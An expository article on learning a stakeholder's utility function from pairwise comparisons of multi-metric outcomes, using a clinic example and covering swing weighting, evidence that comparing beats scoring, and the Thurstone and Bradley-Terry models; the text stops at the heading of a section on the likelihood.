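# Learning a stakeholder's utility function from pairwise comparisons of multi-metric outcomes

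## What is a utility function over several metrics, and why not just ask for it?

Preference elicitation is the work of finding out what a person wants in enough detail that someone else, or a machine, can choose on that person's behalf. It becomes hard when several metrics describe every outcome and no option does best on all of them. The person then has to trade one metric against another, and few people can write down the rate at which they would do it. One remedy is to show the person two outcomes at a time, ask which is better, and look for a formula that fits the answers. Economists call such a formula a utility function: a rule that gives each outcome one number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. (Decision analysts often keep the word "utility" for choices among gambles and say "value function" where the outcomes are certain. Researchers in machine learning mostly say "utility"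 for both.)

Suppose a clinic has to choose one of four appointment systems. Its director is the stakeholder (often called the "decision-maker"), the person whose preferences the choice should serve. She judges each system on speed of access, urgent cases seen in time, and money saved. The clinic scales each of these metrics from 0 to 1, with higher better, and a system's three numbers are called a bundle. The systems are A = (0.8, 0.4, 0.5), B = (0.5, 0.9, 0.6), C = (0.9, 0.7, 0.2) and D = (0.3, 0.5, 0.9).

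Some of the director's choices can be predicted knowing only that she prefers more of each metric. One bundle dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and strictly better on at least one. A dominates (0.7, 0.4, 0.3), so she would never choose the second when A is available. None of A, B, C and D dominates another. C gives the fastest access but saves the least money, D does the reverse, and every other pair also involves a tradeoff. All four are therefore on the Pareto front, the set of bundles that no other bundle dominates. Keeney and Raiffa (1993), in *Tradeoffs under Certainty*, treat this as the normal case, since dominance may eliminate a few options but seldom leaves only one.

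The simplest rule that goes further multiplies each metric by a weight and adds up the results:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Suppose the director's weights are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), although she has never written them down. The utility of A is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62. B comes to 0.64, C to 0.70 and D to 0.48, so she should choose C. A director with other weights may be better off with a different option from the same front.

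| Weights (speed, urgent cases, savings) | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.48 | C |
| (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 | A |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.54 | B |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.70 | D |

Every bundle on the front is the best choice for some possible stakeholder. But for a particular stakeholder, a dominated bundle can have higher utility than one on the front. Under the first set of weights, for example, the dominated bundle (0.7, 0.4, 0.3) has a utility of 0.53, which is higher than that of D, a bundle on the front. Mapping the whole front is also wasteful when each outcome takes a slow or expensive experiment to observe, because the stakeholder usually cares about only part of it. Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) give this as one reason to learn the utility function instead.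 Their method, described in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, alternates between questions to the stakeholder and rounds of experiments.

Similar problems arise outside clinics. Lin and colleagues tested their method on a simulated vehicle design problem. They also had in mind A/B tests, the online experiments in which a firm shows different versions of a product to different users and records several outcomes. In public policy, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, interviewed people at a large German university about how to decarbonise the campus's energy supply, and arrived at eleven metrics, from investment cost to the number of truck deliveries. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*,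 had people compare the overall results of policies for allocating donor hearts. Developers of AI systems face the same difficulty when they train a reward model, a program that gives each output of another model a single number, because people want answers to be both helpful and safe, and these goals can conflict.

### From weighted sums to general utility functions

The weighted sum is the linear form of utility. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the order of the bundles unchanged. Only the ratios between weights matter, so analysts can scale the weights to add up to 1. With the director's ratio of 0.3 to 0.5, a gain of 0.10 on urgent cases makes up for a loss of 0.06 on speed, and in the linear form this rate is the same everywhere on the scale.

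People's real rates often vary along the scale. A director might care a great deal about getting the wait down from 60 days to 31 and rather less about getting it from 30 down to 1. The additive form allows for this by giving each metric its own curve:

u(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + v₃(x₃)

In *Multiattribute value elicitation*, Morton (2017) draws such a curve for the price of a house, using a 100-point scale. A saving of £40,000 is worth 50 points to a buyer looking at a £220,000 house and only about 30 to one looking at a £160,000 house. Most of the curves that Bergup and colleagues collected on the campus bend the same way, with stakeholders valuing an improvement more when performance was poor to begin with.

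In the general form, u(x₁, x₂, x₃) can be any rule, including one in which the value of faster access depends on how much money the clinic has saved. Zilberstein and colleagues proved that if two people's utilities can be any functions that never fall as a metric improves, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of metrics. Learning a utility function from a manageable number of questions therefore requires assuming some structure, and most people assume that utility is a sum of terms, one for each metric.

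Preferential independence is the assumption that justifies using a sum. It holds if, whenever two bundles have the same levels on any of the metrics, the stakeholder's preference between them does not depend on what those levels are. Under this assumption, if the director prefers (0.5, 0.7, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.4, 0.1), she must also prefer (0.5, 0.7, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.4, 0.9). But her preference might well reverse, because savings of 0.9 would let her hire an extra doctor for urgent cases and so take the faster system. With savings of 0.1 she could not hire the doctor, so she would want the system that protects urgent patients.

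An additive utility implies the condition because the shared metrics contribute the same amount to both sums and cancel. The converse needs further assumptions. Bouyssou and Pirlot show in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that, with at least three metrics that matter to the stakeholder, independence guarantees an additive utility if her preferences form a consistent ranking and the metrics vary finely enough for a change on one to offset a change on another exactly. With two metrics, the theorem needs a further condition. Independence may not be enough when the metrics vary coarsely. Bouyssou and Pirlot give a ranking of nine bundles, built from three levels on each of two metrics, that satisfies independence but that no additive function can reproduce.

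Independence does not always hold in practice. Bouyssou and Pirlot, who describe it as almost universally accepted among analysts, give the example of people who prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so that their preference about wine depends on the main course. Defenders of independence usually attribute such failures to badly chosen metrics. In Morton's example, a house buyer wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but has little use for both, and the solution is to replace the two metrics with one for places to exercise.

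The campus study suggests that choosing metrics carefully does not always make a weighted sum fit. Bergup and colleagues spent a full round of interviews choosing their metrics, then showed the eleven stakeholders hypothetical outcomes to find out whether a sum suited them. It mostly did not, because stakeholders were unwilling to let a very good result on one metric make up for a very bad one on another. The team switched to a formula that can be adjusted between a weighted sum and a weighted product, and set it close to the product. This choice can change how options compare. If the clinic multiplies the metrics together, each raised to the power of its weight, C's poor savings bring it level with B at 0.62, whereas the sum had C ahead by 0.06. The weighted sum is therefore best treated as a working approximation, and it will misrepresent stakeholders who feel strongly about bad results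 on any one metric.

### Why stated weights mislead

The linear form needs only three weights, so the obvious approach is to ask the director for them. She might say that speed is "half of what matters", and somebody would enter 0.5 as its weight.

A weight of 0.5 has no meaning until the metric's range is set. Suppose that waits run from 1 day to 60 days, so that a score of 1 on speed stands for 1 day and a score of 0 for 60. A weight of 0.5 is then the value of the entire 59-day improvement, or about 0.0085 per day. Now suppose that all the systems on offer have waits between 1 and 2 days, and speed is scored over that range instead. If the director still says 0.5, a day counts for 59 times as much as it did. Her weights would then mean that she would let urgent cases drop from the best level to the worst in exchange for cutting the wait by anything over 0.6 of a day. To express her original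 values, she would have to lower the weight on speed to about 0.017 and raise the other two to 0.59 and 0.39, which she is unlikely to work out in her head.

Bouyssou and Pirlot call it "a common but critical mistake" to set weights by asking whether one metric is more important than another. Morton regards such questions as meaningless, even though people readily answer them. Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing for systems engineers, reported that many analysts who do not know the mathematical theory make this mistake, setting weights by importance alone.

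Experiments show that people do not adjust their weights for a metric's range unprompted. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) reports two experiments that varied the range of a metric and found that direct ratings of importance did not respond to it. An earlier set of experiments, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), compared a method that asks for ratios between weights with one that estimates the weights by regression. Subjects adjusted too little under both, though the bias was smaller with regression. The same experiments tested whether this could be explained by people having some natural range in mind when they talk about importance, but weights based on that intuitive range were no better than the others.

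The standard fix is swing weighting, which Bergup and colleagues credit to the decision researchers von Winterfeldt and Edwards. The analyst first sets the range of each metric, then asks about improvements across those ranges. In Morton's version, a buyer imagines owning a house that is as bad as possible on every metric. It costs £220,000, is far from the centre, has no character and measures only 500 square feet. A fairy godmother offers to raise one feature to its best level, and the buyer chooses which to improve first, then which to improve next. The buyer then rates each improvement as a fraction of the first choice, giving 1.00 for cost, 0.85 for closeness, 0.50 for size and 0.30 for character. The clinic's director would start from (0, 0, 0) and raise speed first. If she knew her preferences perfectly, she would rate the full improvement in urgent cases at 0.6 of the value of the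 full improvement in speed, and the full improvement in savings at 0.4. Dividing 1, 0.6 and 0.4 by their total recovers her weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Swing weighting gives the numbers a definite meaning, and it is a serious option when a stakeholder has an hour to spare and an analyst to help. But the questions are still hard to answer. Fischer's subjects adjusted their swing weights to the range, but by less than the theory requires. The same was true of their trade-off weights, which are found by having a person worsen one bundle until it is exactly as good as another. Keeney and Raiffa put a similar question at the centre of the subject, asking how much of one objective a person would give up for a fixed gain on another. Yet trade-off judgements gave the most important metric more weight than swing judgements did, so two respectable methods can yield different weights for the same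 person. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) lists twelve important errors that people frequently make with judgements of this kind. Some stakeholders also decline to answer. One of the eleven on the campus would not weight the environmental metrics at all, explaining that long professional experience in the field made general statements difficult.

### Ordinal and cardinal information

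These questions are difficult partly because of the kind of information they call for. Ordinal information gives only the order, for example that the director prefers C to B, B to A, and A to D. Cardinal information also gives the size of the differences, for example that the step from B to C (0.06) is three times the step from A to B (0.02). Bouyssou and Pirlot note that if a utility function only has to reproduce the order, any increasing transformation of it works equally well. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 would therefore serve for D, A, B and C as well as 0.48, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.70 do.

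Even specialists can easily lose track of whether a given formula is ordinal or cardinal. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions*, Dyer and Smith (2022) recount their own disagreement over an additive function from a 1998 study. Dyer had called the function "measurable" in a draft, which means that differences in its values represent strength of preference. Smith objected that the study had never mentioned measurability, and that preferential independence is enough to justify a sum without measurability.

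The distinction also affects which formulas count as different. Health economists multiply length of life by quality of life to get the quality-adjusted life year. Morton uses this measure to show where sums fail, since an extra life span of zero is worth nothing however good the health in it. But as long as both factors are above zero, the logarithm of the product is a sum, and it ranks every pair of lives in the same order as the product. Telling the two formulas apart therefore requires reports of how much better one life is than another, not just which is better.

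Morton observes that an outsider can learn a person's preferences by watching what she chooses from a menu, but only she can tell, by introspection, how strong those preferences are. Swing weights depend on that introspection because the director has to say that one improvement is worth 0.6 of another. She can say that she prefers C to B without judging how much more she prefers it.

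## Why is it easier to compare two outcomes than to score one?

Suppose someone asks the clinic's director to score appointment system B out of 100. She first has to invent a scale by deciding what 100 stands for, which might be the best system she can imagine or the best she has ever worked with, and how much worse a system has to be to lose ten points. If she gives B 64, she has to use the same scale for A, because otherwise a 60 for A wouldn't necessarily put it below B. If a colleague scores C and D for her, the colleague has to use that scale too, even though it exists only in her head.

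Comparing B with C avoids most of this. C serves as the reference point, and the director only has to judge whether B is better or worse. If she is in a harsher mood than yesterday, she judges both systems more harshly, so the effect mostly cancels out.

### Absolute and relative judgement

Psychologists have studied a simple version of the scoring problem, in which a listener hears one tone at a time from a numbered set that differs only in pitch and identifies each tone by its number. Miller (1956) reviewed such experiments in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. Listeners never confused two or three tones and seldom confused four, but they often confused five or more. Miller expressed the limit in bits, each of which doubles the number of equally likely alternatives that a person can tell apart. The limit for pitch was 2.5 bits, or about six tones. It was about five levels for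 loudness and four for the saltiness of water. The average over all the simple qualities that researchers had measured by then was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 levels.

Spreading the tones further apart hardly helped. Listeners who could name five high tones and five low tones separately could not name all ten in a single series. A finer answer scale did not help either. When people judged the position of a pointer between two marks, they conveyed the same amount of information whether they could answer with any number from 0 to 100 or only with the positions that occurred. If the same holds for appointment systems, a 100-point scale may not get much more information from the director than a ten-point one.

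People can hear the difference between two tones even when they have trouble identifying each one. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) reviews experiments in which people could tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when those were the only items in the set, but did considerably worse on the same two items in a larger set. Miller lists three main ways around the limit, and the first is to judge items relative to one another.

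Stewart and colleagues go further and propose that people may not use a lasting inner scale even when they name single items. In their model, a person judges the difference between the current item and the previous one, then combines it with the experimenter's feedback on the previous item. They built the model partly to explain why answers consistently lean towards the previous item. For example, people overestimate a quiet tone if it follows a loud one. They also name tones more accurately when each is close in loudness to the one before. The director would be worse off than these listeners, because nobody tells her the right score after she gives hers.

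*Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two experiments as evidence against this model, and contrasts it with the rival view that people consult stored memories of earlier items. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative judgment and knowledge of the category structure*, grant that people need some long-term knowledge when the items are unevenly spaced, but argue that this knowledge need not be a stored absolute scale. Both sides are trying to explain why people who can easily tell two items apart are so bad at naming one of them. That gap makes comparisons attractive whichever side is right.

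### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Naming tones is very different from evaluating something. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) covers a wider range of judgements, in seven experiments with 100 people each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay (20 cents in this case). Each participant received, at random, either a version that asked for numbers or one that presented the same questions in pairs and asked which had the larger answer.

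Participants rated ten taglines for a product, estimated how much of a box a circle filled, counted misspelled words in paragraphs, guessed people's ages from photographs, estimated distances between American cities, identified the frequencies of piano notes, and rated how relevant image results were to the search "Internet". To compare the two formats, Shah and colleagues converted the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error. For the five tasks with correct answers, the error is the share of comparisons that were wrong. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, it is how often people disagreed with one another.

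| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Circle areas | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Search relevance | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

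Comparing was more accurate in every row, though by very different amounts. Random guessing would put two city distances in the wrong order 50% of the time. People who estimated the distances in numbers did only slightly better than that, while those who compared them were wrong only 17% of the time. People did badly at judging the number of spelling mistakes in both formats, which is not very surprising because a person who compares two paragraphs still has to find the mistakes in each.

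The times are for the whole task. They make comparing look somewhat faster than it is, because pairing up the questions leaves fewer to answer. If each question went into just one pair, people spent about 10 seconds on each comparison of distances and 19 on each estimate. On the same assumption, they spent about 50 seconds on each comparison of taglines but only 34 on each rating.

The tagline task is most like the director's because it was a matter of opinion and participants had to consider originality, clarity and relevance together. It also had the smallest gap in error, two percentage points, which could easily be chance with about fifty people in each group.

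Comparisons can have a lower error per answer and still give a worse overall result, because a comparison carries at most one bit and a score can carry more. Shah and colleagues therefore tested combined answers from several people. For three of the tasks, they repeatedly drew five scorers and five comparers at random, estimated the underlying quantities from each group's answers with a statistical model, and rescaled the estimates to measure their distance from the truth. The average squared error for city distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling, scores had the lower error, 0.350 against 0.358, but that difference is tiny compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks. Which format gives the lower squared error depends on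 how much less noisy the comparisons are, and Shah and colleagues also derived bounds for this.

### Why not collect scores and convert them?

There is an argument that results like these should not happen. Anyone who has two scores can work out which is higher, but nobody can recover the scores from the comparison. Scores would therefore seem to contain everything that comparisons do and more. Information theory has a theorem to this effect, the data processing inequality. Write θ for the true values, S for the scores and C for comparisons that someone calculates from the scores. Then

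I(θ; C) ≤ I(θ; S)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Processing data can lose information about the truth and can never add any. It would follow that one should always ask for scores and sort them afterwards.

The theorem is correct, but it requires that C be calculated from S. A person comparing two distances would meet that condition only if she estimated each in miles and then checked which number was larger. If people did this, their direct comparisons would be wrong about as often as comparisons calculated from their estimates. For city distances, direct comparisons were wrong 17% of the time, while those calculated from estimates were wrong 46% of the time. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare by first scoring. Perhaps the participants pictured a map and saw that one line was longer, without estimating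 either distance in miles.

In these experiments, different people did the scoring and the comparing, though they were randomly assigned. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same people do both. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, scored 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities. Zhao and colleagues then converted the scores into comparisons of the same pairs and measured how much the experts agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted scores.

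Some of that gap probably comes from the coarseness of the scale. Scoring fifty paintings on five levels must produce many ties, and an expert who slightly prefers one of two paintings she scored 4 cannot record that preference. So the result is compatible with her having a fairly fine inner sense of quality that she draws on in both formats. But sorting the scores cannot recover the preferences she was unable to record.

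In *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli*, Satake, Nagano and colleagues (2023) had ten people rate fifteen kinds of stroking sensation on a seven-point scale and then compare only the pairs with equal or neighbouring ratings. This took an average of 54 comparisons instead of the 105 needed to cover every pair. One participant had given the lowest rating to the same stimulus at three different speeds, and after the comparisons the three had a clear order. One or two comparisons per pair would produce some kind of order even if the person were guessing, so this result calls for a little caution.

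### Agreement and speed in other human studies

The painting experiment also shows how hard it is for experts to share a scale. They had studied reference paintings for the score levels and could look at them again at any time, yet one expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. The share of scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. The different paintings that each panel judged may explain some of this variation, but are unlikely to explain all of it. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the paintings from each expert's answers, the correlation between an individual's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores.

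However, the comparisons took about 108 hours of expert time, against about 7 for the scores, because there were 612 pairs to compare and only 50 paintings to score. Three experts' scores, roughly an hour and a half of work, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the full scoring panel's. One expert's comparisons, roughly seven hours of work, gave a ranking that correlated at 0.86 with the full comparing panel's. These correlations are only roughly comparable because they are with different panels' rankings, but an organiser paying by the hour might well have chosen the scores.

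In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) tested comparisons against separate ratings, with two videos per page in both formats. The videos showed an animated character gesturing as it spoke, with movements from three machine learning models, and participants judged how human-like the movements were. The 100 participants who passed the attention checks used both formats, in random order. A page took 25 seconds on average when they compared the two videos and 31 when they rated each one separately. This difference may be partly due to the website, which let people play both videos at once only when they were comparing. Agreement between raters, calculated for the average of twelve people's answers, was 0.77 with comparisons and 0.62 with ratings. Comparing was preferred by 56% of participants, which is not reliably different from half.

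How much time comparing saves seems to depend on how long the items take to examine. In a study with only five participants, *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) found that people took 10.7 seconds to compare two paintings and 27.3 seconds to score one. In a similar test, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) had eight people judge image captions. Comparing was only slightly faster because it meant reading twice as many captions, but agreement was again higher and participants found comparing more natural. Comparing two bundles is more like comparing captions than paintings, because the director has to read six numbers before she can choose.

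*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), cited by Zhao and colleagues, reports the same pattern among professional evaluators. Annotators agreed more when they saw two translations side by side than when they marked the errors in one at a time.

### Comparative judgement in exam marking

Education researchers have tried comparison on a larger scale through comparative judgement. Examiners read two pieces of work and say which is better, instead of marking each one, and a statistical model turns many such judgements into a measurement scale. In the adaptive version, software re-estimates every essay's position after each round and next pairs it with essays close to it, since comparing a brilliant essay with a dreadful one reveals little. Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain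 a highly reliable rank order*, had 23 teachers and examiners judge 564 geography essays with the adaptive method and reported a reliability of 0.97 out of a possible 1.

Critics have argued that adaptive pairing inflates such figures. The usual coefficient is the share of the spread in the essays' estimated positions that is not error under the model. If all the essays are equally good and the judges toss coins, an essay that wins its first few rounds still moves up the scale, and the software then pairs it with other essays that have also been lucky. It wins about half of those contests, as the model predicts for an essay at that position, so it stays up. The estimated positions end up well spread out and the coefficient looks respectable, even though the essays are equally good.

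Two conference papers address the problem: Bramley and Wheadon's *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) and Vitello and Bramley's *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (2017). *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, which supports the method and ranks it among "game-changing innovations", also accepts that Bramley's investigations identified a problem in the adaptive part of the algorithm.

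Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, examined another measure, split-halves reliability, alongside the usual one in 101 datasets from a range of disciplines. The analyst divides the judges into two groups, builds a scale from each group's judgements and checks how well the two scales match. If one group rates an essay too highly by chance, the other is no more likely to do so, as long as nobody has used the results to choose the pairs.

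Even if the reliability figure of 0.97 is sound, it doesn't show how much of that reliability comes from comparing. Each essay is compared many times, often by different judges, whereas an ordinary mark may come from a single examiner. Averaging several examiners' marks would also make the result more reliable, so the question in the title of *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* is a fair one.

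### From one quality to several

In most of these tasks, people judged a single quality, such as distance, age or human-likeness. With a bundle of metrics, a comparison gives the director a reference point on each metric but not a rate of exchange between them. She can see that B is 0.3 worse than A on speed, 0.5 better on urgent cases and 0.1 better on savings, but she still has to do the hard part, which is deciding whether the gains outweigh the loss. Comparing should still be easier than scoring A on its own, because scoring would require the same kind of decision and she would also have to invent the scale.

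Judging more metrics at once also reduces accuracy on each. Miller describes an experiment in which listeners judged six features of a tone at once. They conveyed 7.2 bits in total, compared with 2.5 bits for pitch alone, but only 1.2 bits per feature. *Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* raises the related concern that choosing between two written arguments forces raters to collapse many dimensions into one (an earlier study had counted fifteen). A single overall score has the same problem. Scoring each dimension separately avoids it, but then someone has to supply the weights for combining the scores.

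The little evidence on judgements that combine several qualities is mixed. Comparing had its smallest advantage with taglines, where participants considered three qualities. With the Chinese paintings, its advantage in agreement was largest for overall quality and smallest for coloration, perhaps because experts have more freedom to decide what counts towards a good score for overall quality. Neither task required people to trade stated numbers off against one another.

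Most of these studies judge a format by how well different people agree, which suits exams because examiners are supposed to agree. But two clinic directors with different weights should disagree about A and B, and a single stakeholder doesn't need to share a scale with anyone. Some of the advantage that comparisons had in these studies would therefore not carry over to her. A better test for a single stakeholder is whether she gives the same answer twice. Zhao and colleagues showed each of their experts 30 pairs a second time. The most consistent expert repeated 93% of the earlier verdicts and the least consistent 78%, so even a specialist judging one quality at a time may change her answer on more than a fifth of the pairs.

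## How do comparisons become a utility function?

An expert who changes her answer on a fifth of the pairs is not following a fixed ranking, and the clinic's director won't be either. If the director picks C over B on Monday and B over C on Thursday, no utility function can reproduce both answers, because it can't rank each above the other. The standard remedy is a random utility model, in which every bundle has a true utility but the director acts on that utility plus some random noise, which varies from one occasion to the next. The noise will often reverse her choice if B and C are close in utility, but seldom if they are far apart. How often she picks C therefore shows how far apart the two utilities are, relative to the noise.

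### Thurstone's model

The first such model came from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He recalled in *The Measurement of Value* that he had worked on the equation for many months, "longer than I should admit".

Applied to the clinic, his idea is that looking at C evokes a value in the director's mind, and that this value varies from one occasion to the next. The values form a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on C's true utility u_C, with standard deviation σ_C. B evokes values in the same way, and the director picks whichever bundle has the larger value at that moment. She picks C, in other words, whenever the difference between the two draws is above zero. That difference also has a normal distribution. Its mean is u_C − u_B, and its variance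 is

s² = σ_C² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Cσ_B

where r is the correlation between the two draws. The chance that the difference is positive is then

P(C over B) = Φ((u_C − u_B)/s)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When the utilities are equal, this gives Φ(0), which is 0.5.

The correlation r matters because the director sees both bundles at once. Thurstone described two effects that push r in opposite directions. The director's mood raises or lowers both values together, which makes r positive and s smaller. The mood then cancels out of the comparison, so the choice is steadier than either value on its own. Contrast makes r negative, because an unusually good bundle makes the other look worse.

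In this full form the model has too many unknowns. If every pair has its own correlation, each new pair adds an unknown along with its equation, and no amount of data will settle them all. If one correlation serves for every pair, five specimens are enough, since they form ten pairs and leave nine unknowns. Thurstone listed five cases with successively stronger assumptions, ending with Case V, in which all the standard deviations are equal and the draws are uncorrelated. Then s is √2 times the common standard deviation σ, and

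u_C − u_B = 1.4142 × σ × x

where x is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the observed proportion. If the director picks C over B on 64% of occasions, x is 0.36 and the two systems are about half a noise unit apart.

Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and expected a less restrictive case to be more useful. Shah and colleagues note that Case V nevertheless became one of the most popular versions in both theory and practice. Its assumption of equal noise may not hold. For example, the director may have a steady opinion of a middling system like A but a much more changeable one of D, which saves a great deal of money but makes people wait.

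### The Bradley-Terry model

At almost the same time, Ernst Zermelo was working on how to rate chess players who had not all played each other. He gave each player a positive strength π and set the chance that player i beats player j at

P(i beats j) = π_i/(π_i + π_j)

The paper attracted little notice. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is now named after them. A third independent discovery followed in 1957. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that his interest came from taste tests, where tasters tire quickly and find it easier to judge a few samples at a time than many. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, describe more than twenty ways to derive the formula, including one based on the playground game of conkers.

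One of the simplest starts from betting odds. Suppose the director picks C over B at odds of 1.8 to 1, and B over D at odds of 5 to 1. If odds multiply along a chain, she must pick C over D at 9 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and a quantity that adds up along every possible chain has to be the difference between a value for the first option and a value for the last. Writing that value as u/σ gives

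log[P(C over B)/P(B over C)] = (u_C − u_B)/σ

and solving for the probability gives the usual modern form:

P(C over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u_C − u_B)/σ))

This is Zermelo's formula with π = exp(u/σ), where σ sets the amount of noise. A larger σ brings every probability closer to one half.

R. Duncan Luce derived the same model in 1959 from his choice axiom, the assumption that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is available. The chance of choosing an option from any set is then its π divided by the sum of the π values in that set, which for two options is the Bradley-Terry model. If the director saw all four appointment systems at once and σ were 0.1, she would choose C 47% of the time, B 26%, A 21% and D 5%. Economists call this formula the multinomial logit model.

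Bradley-Terry is also a random utility model. It differs from Thurstone's only in its noise, which follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. The value that option i evokes falls below x with probability F_i(x) = exp(−π_i e^(−x/σ)). C beats B if C's value is x and B's is lower, so the probability of this is the integral over x of F_B(x) times the density of C's value, which equals π_C/(π_B + π_C). Hamilton and colleagues explain that this gives the choice between the two models a loose psychological interpretation. Thurstone's model follows if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, which makes the noise normal, and Bradley-Terry follows if the impression is the strongest of those stimuli.

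Few datasets would show which of the two models fits better. The table gives the chance that the director picks the better of two bundles under Bradley-Terry with σ = 0.1 and under Thurstone's model with s = 0.17, the value that brings its curve closest to Bradley-Terry's.

| Utility gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.646 | 0.638 |
| 0.08 | 0.690 | 0.681 |
| 0.22 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
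| 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves are never more than about 0.01 apart. The director would have to answer the same question more than 2,000 times before that difference stood out from sampling error. Bradley cites a comparison on test data about typewriter carbon papers and concludes that the two models give very similar results in applications. The models differ proportionally more in the tails. With a gap of 0.50, the director would pick the worse bundle about once in 150 times under Bradley-Terry and once in 600 under Thurstone, so one careless answer to an easy question distorts a Thurstone fit more. Otherwise, people mostly choose between the models for mathematical convenience.

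### From a value per option to a function of the metrics

In their original form, both models give each option a value of its own. Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of a product, with 372 comparisons in all. The fitting procedure goes back to Zermelo. It starts with a strength of 0.25 for each version, then repeatedly replaces each strength with

π_i = (wins of i) / Σ_j n_ij/(π_i + π_j)

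where n_ij is the number of times tasters compared i with j, and rescales the results to add up to 1. After one round the strengths are 0.14, 0.41, 0.25 and 0.20, and they settle at 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. No taster compared the third version with the fourth, but the model still implies that 62% would prefer the third, because both had been compared with the other two. The fit was good. For example, it implied 24 wins for the first version over the second, which had actually won 28.

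According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), this procedure has been the main method used for the model ever since, although a variant may reach the answer with less computation.

Separate values are little use to the director, however, because they can't predict how she would rate a fifth appointment system she hasn't seen, and estimating them takes a great many answers. In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone wrote that his law applies ideally to one observer who judges every pair several hundred times. Bradley also found that when the model didn't fit, one or more of the items often had a characteristic that the others lacked.

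The way out is to make the value depend on the metrics. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* credits this step to A. Springall, who made the logarithm of each strength a weighted sum of measured variables. For the clinic this means putting u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ into the formula for the probability. Only the difference between the two bundles then matters. Write d for the chosen bundle minus the rejected one, so that picking C over B gives d = (0.4, −0.2, −0.4). The probability of that answer is

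P = 1/(1 + exp(−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃)/σ))

This is logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. Each answer supplies one row of data. The regression has no constant term, because adding the same amount to every bundle's utility changes no comparison. Replacing the logistic curve with Φ gives probit regression, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out. Every answer now helps estimate the same three weights, whichever bundles it concerns, so the director doesn't have to compare any pair more than once.

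### The likelihood

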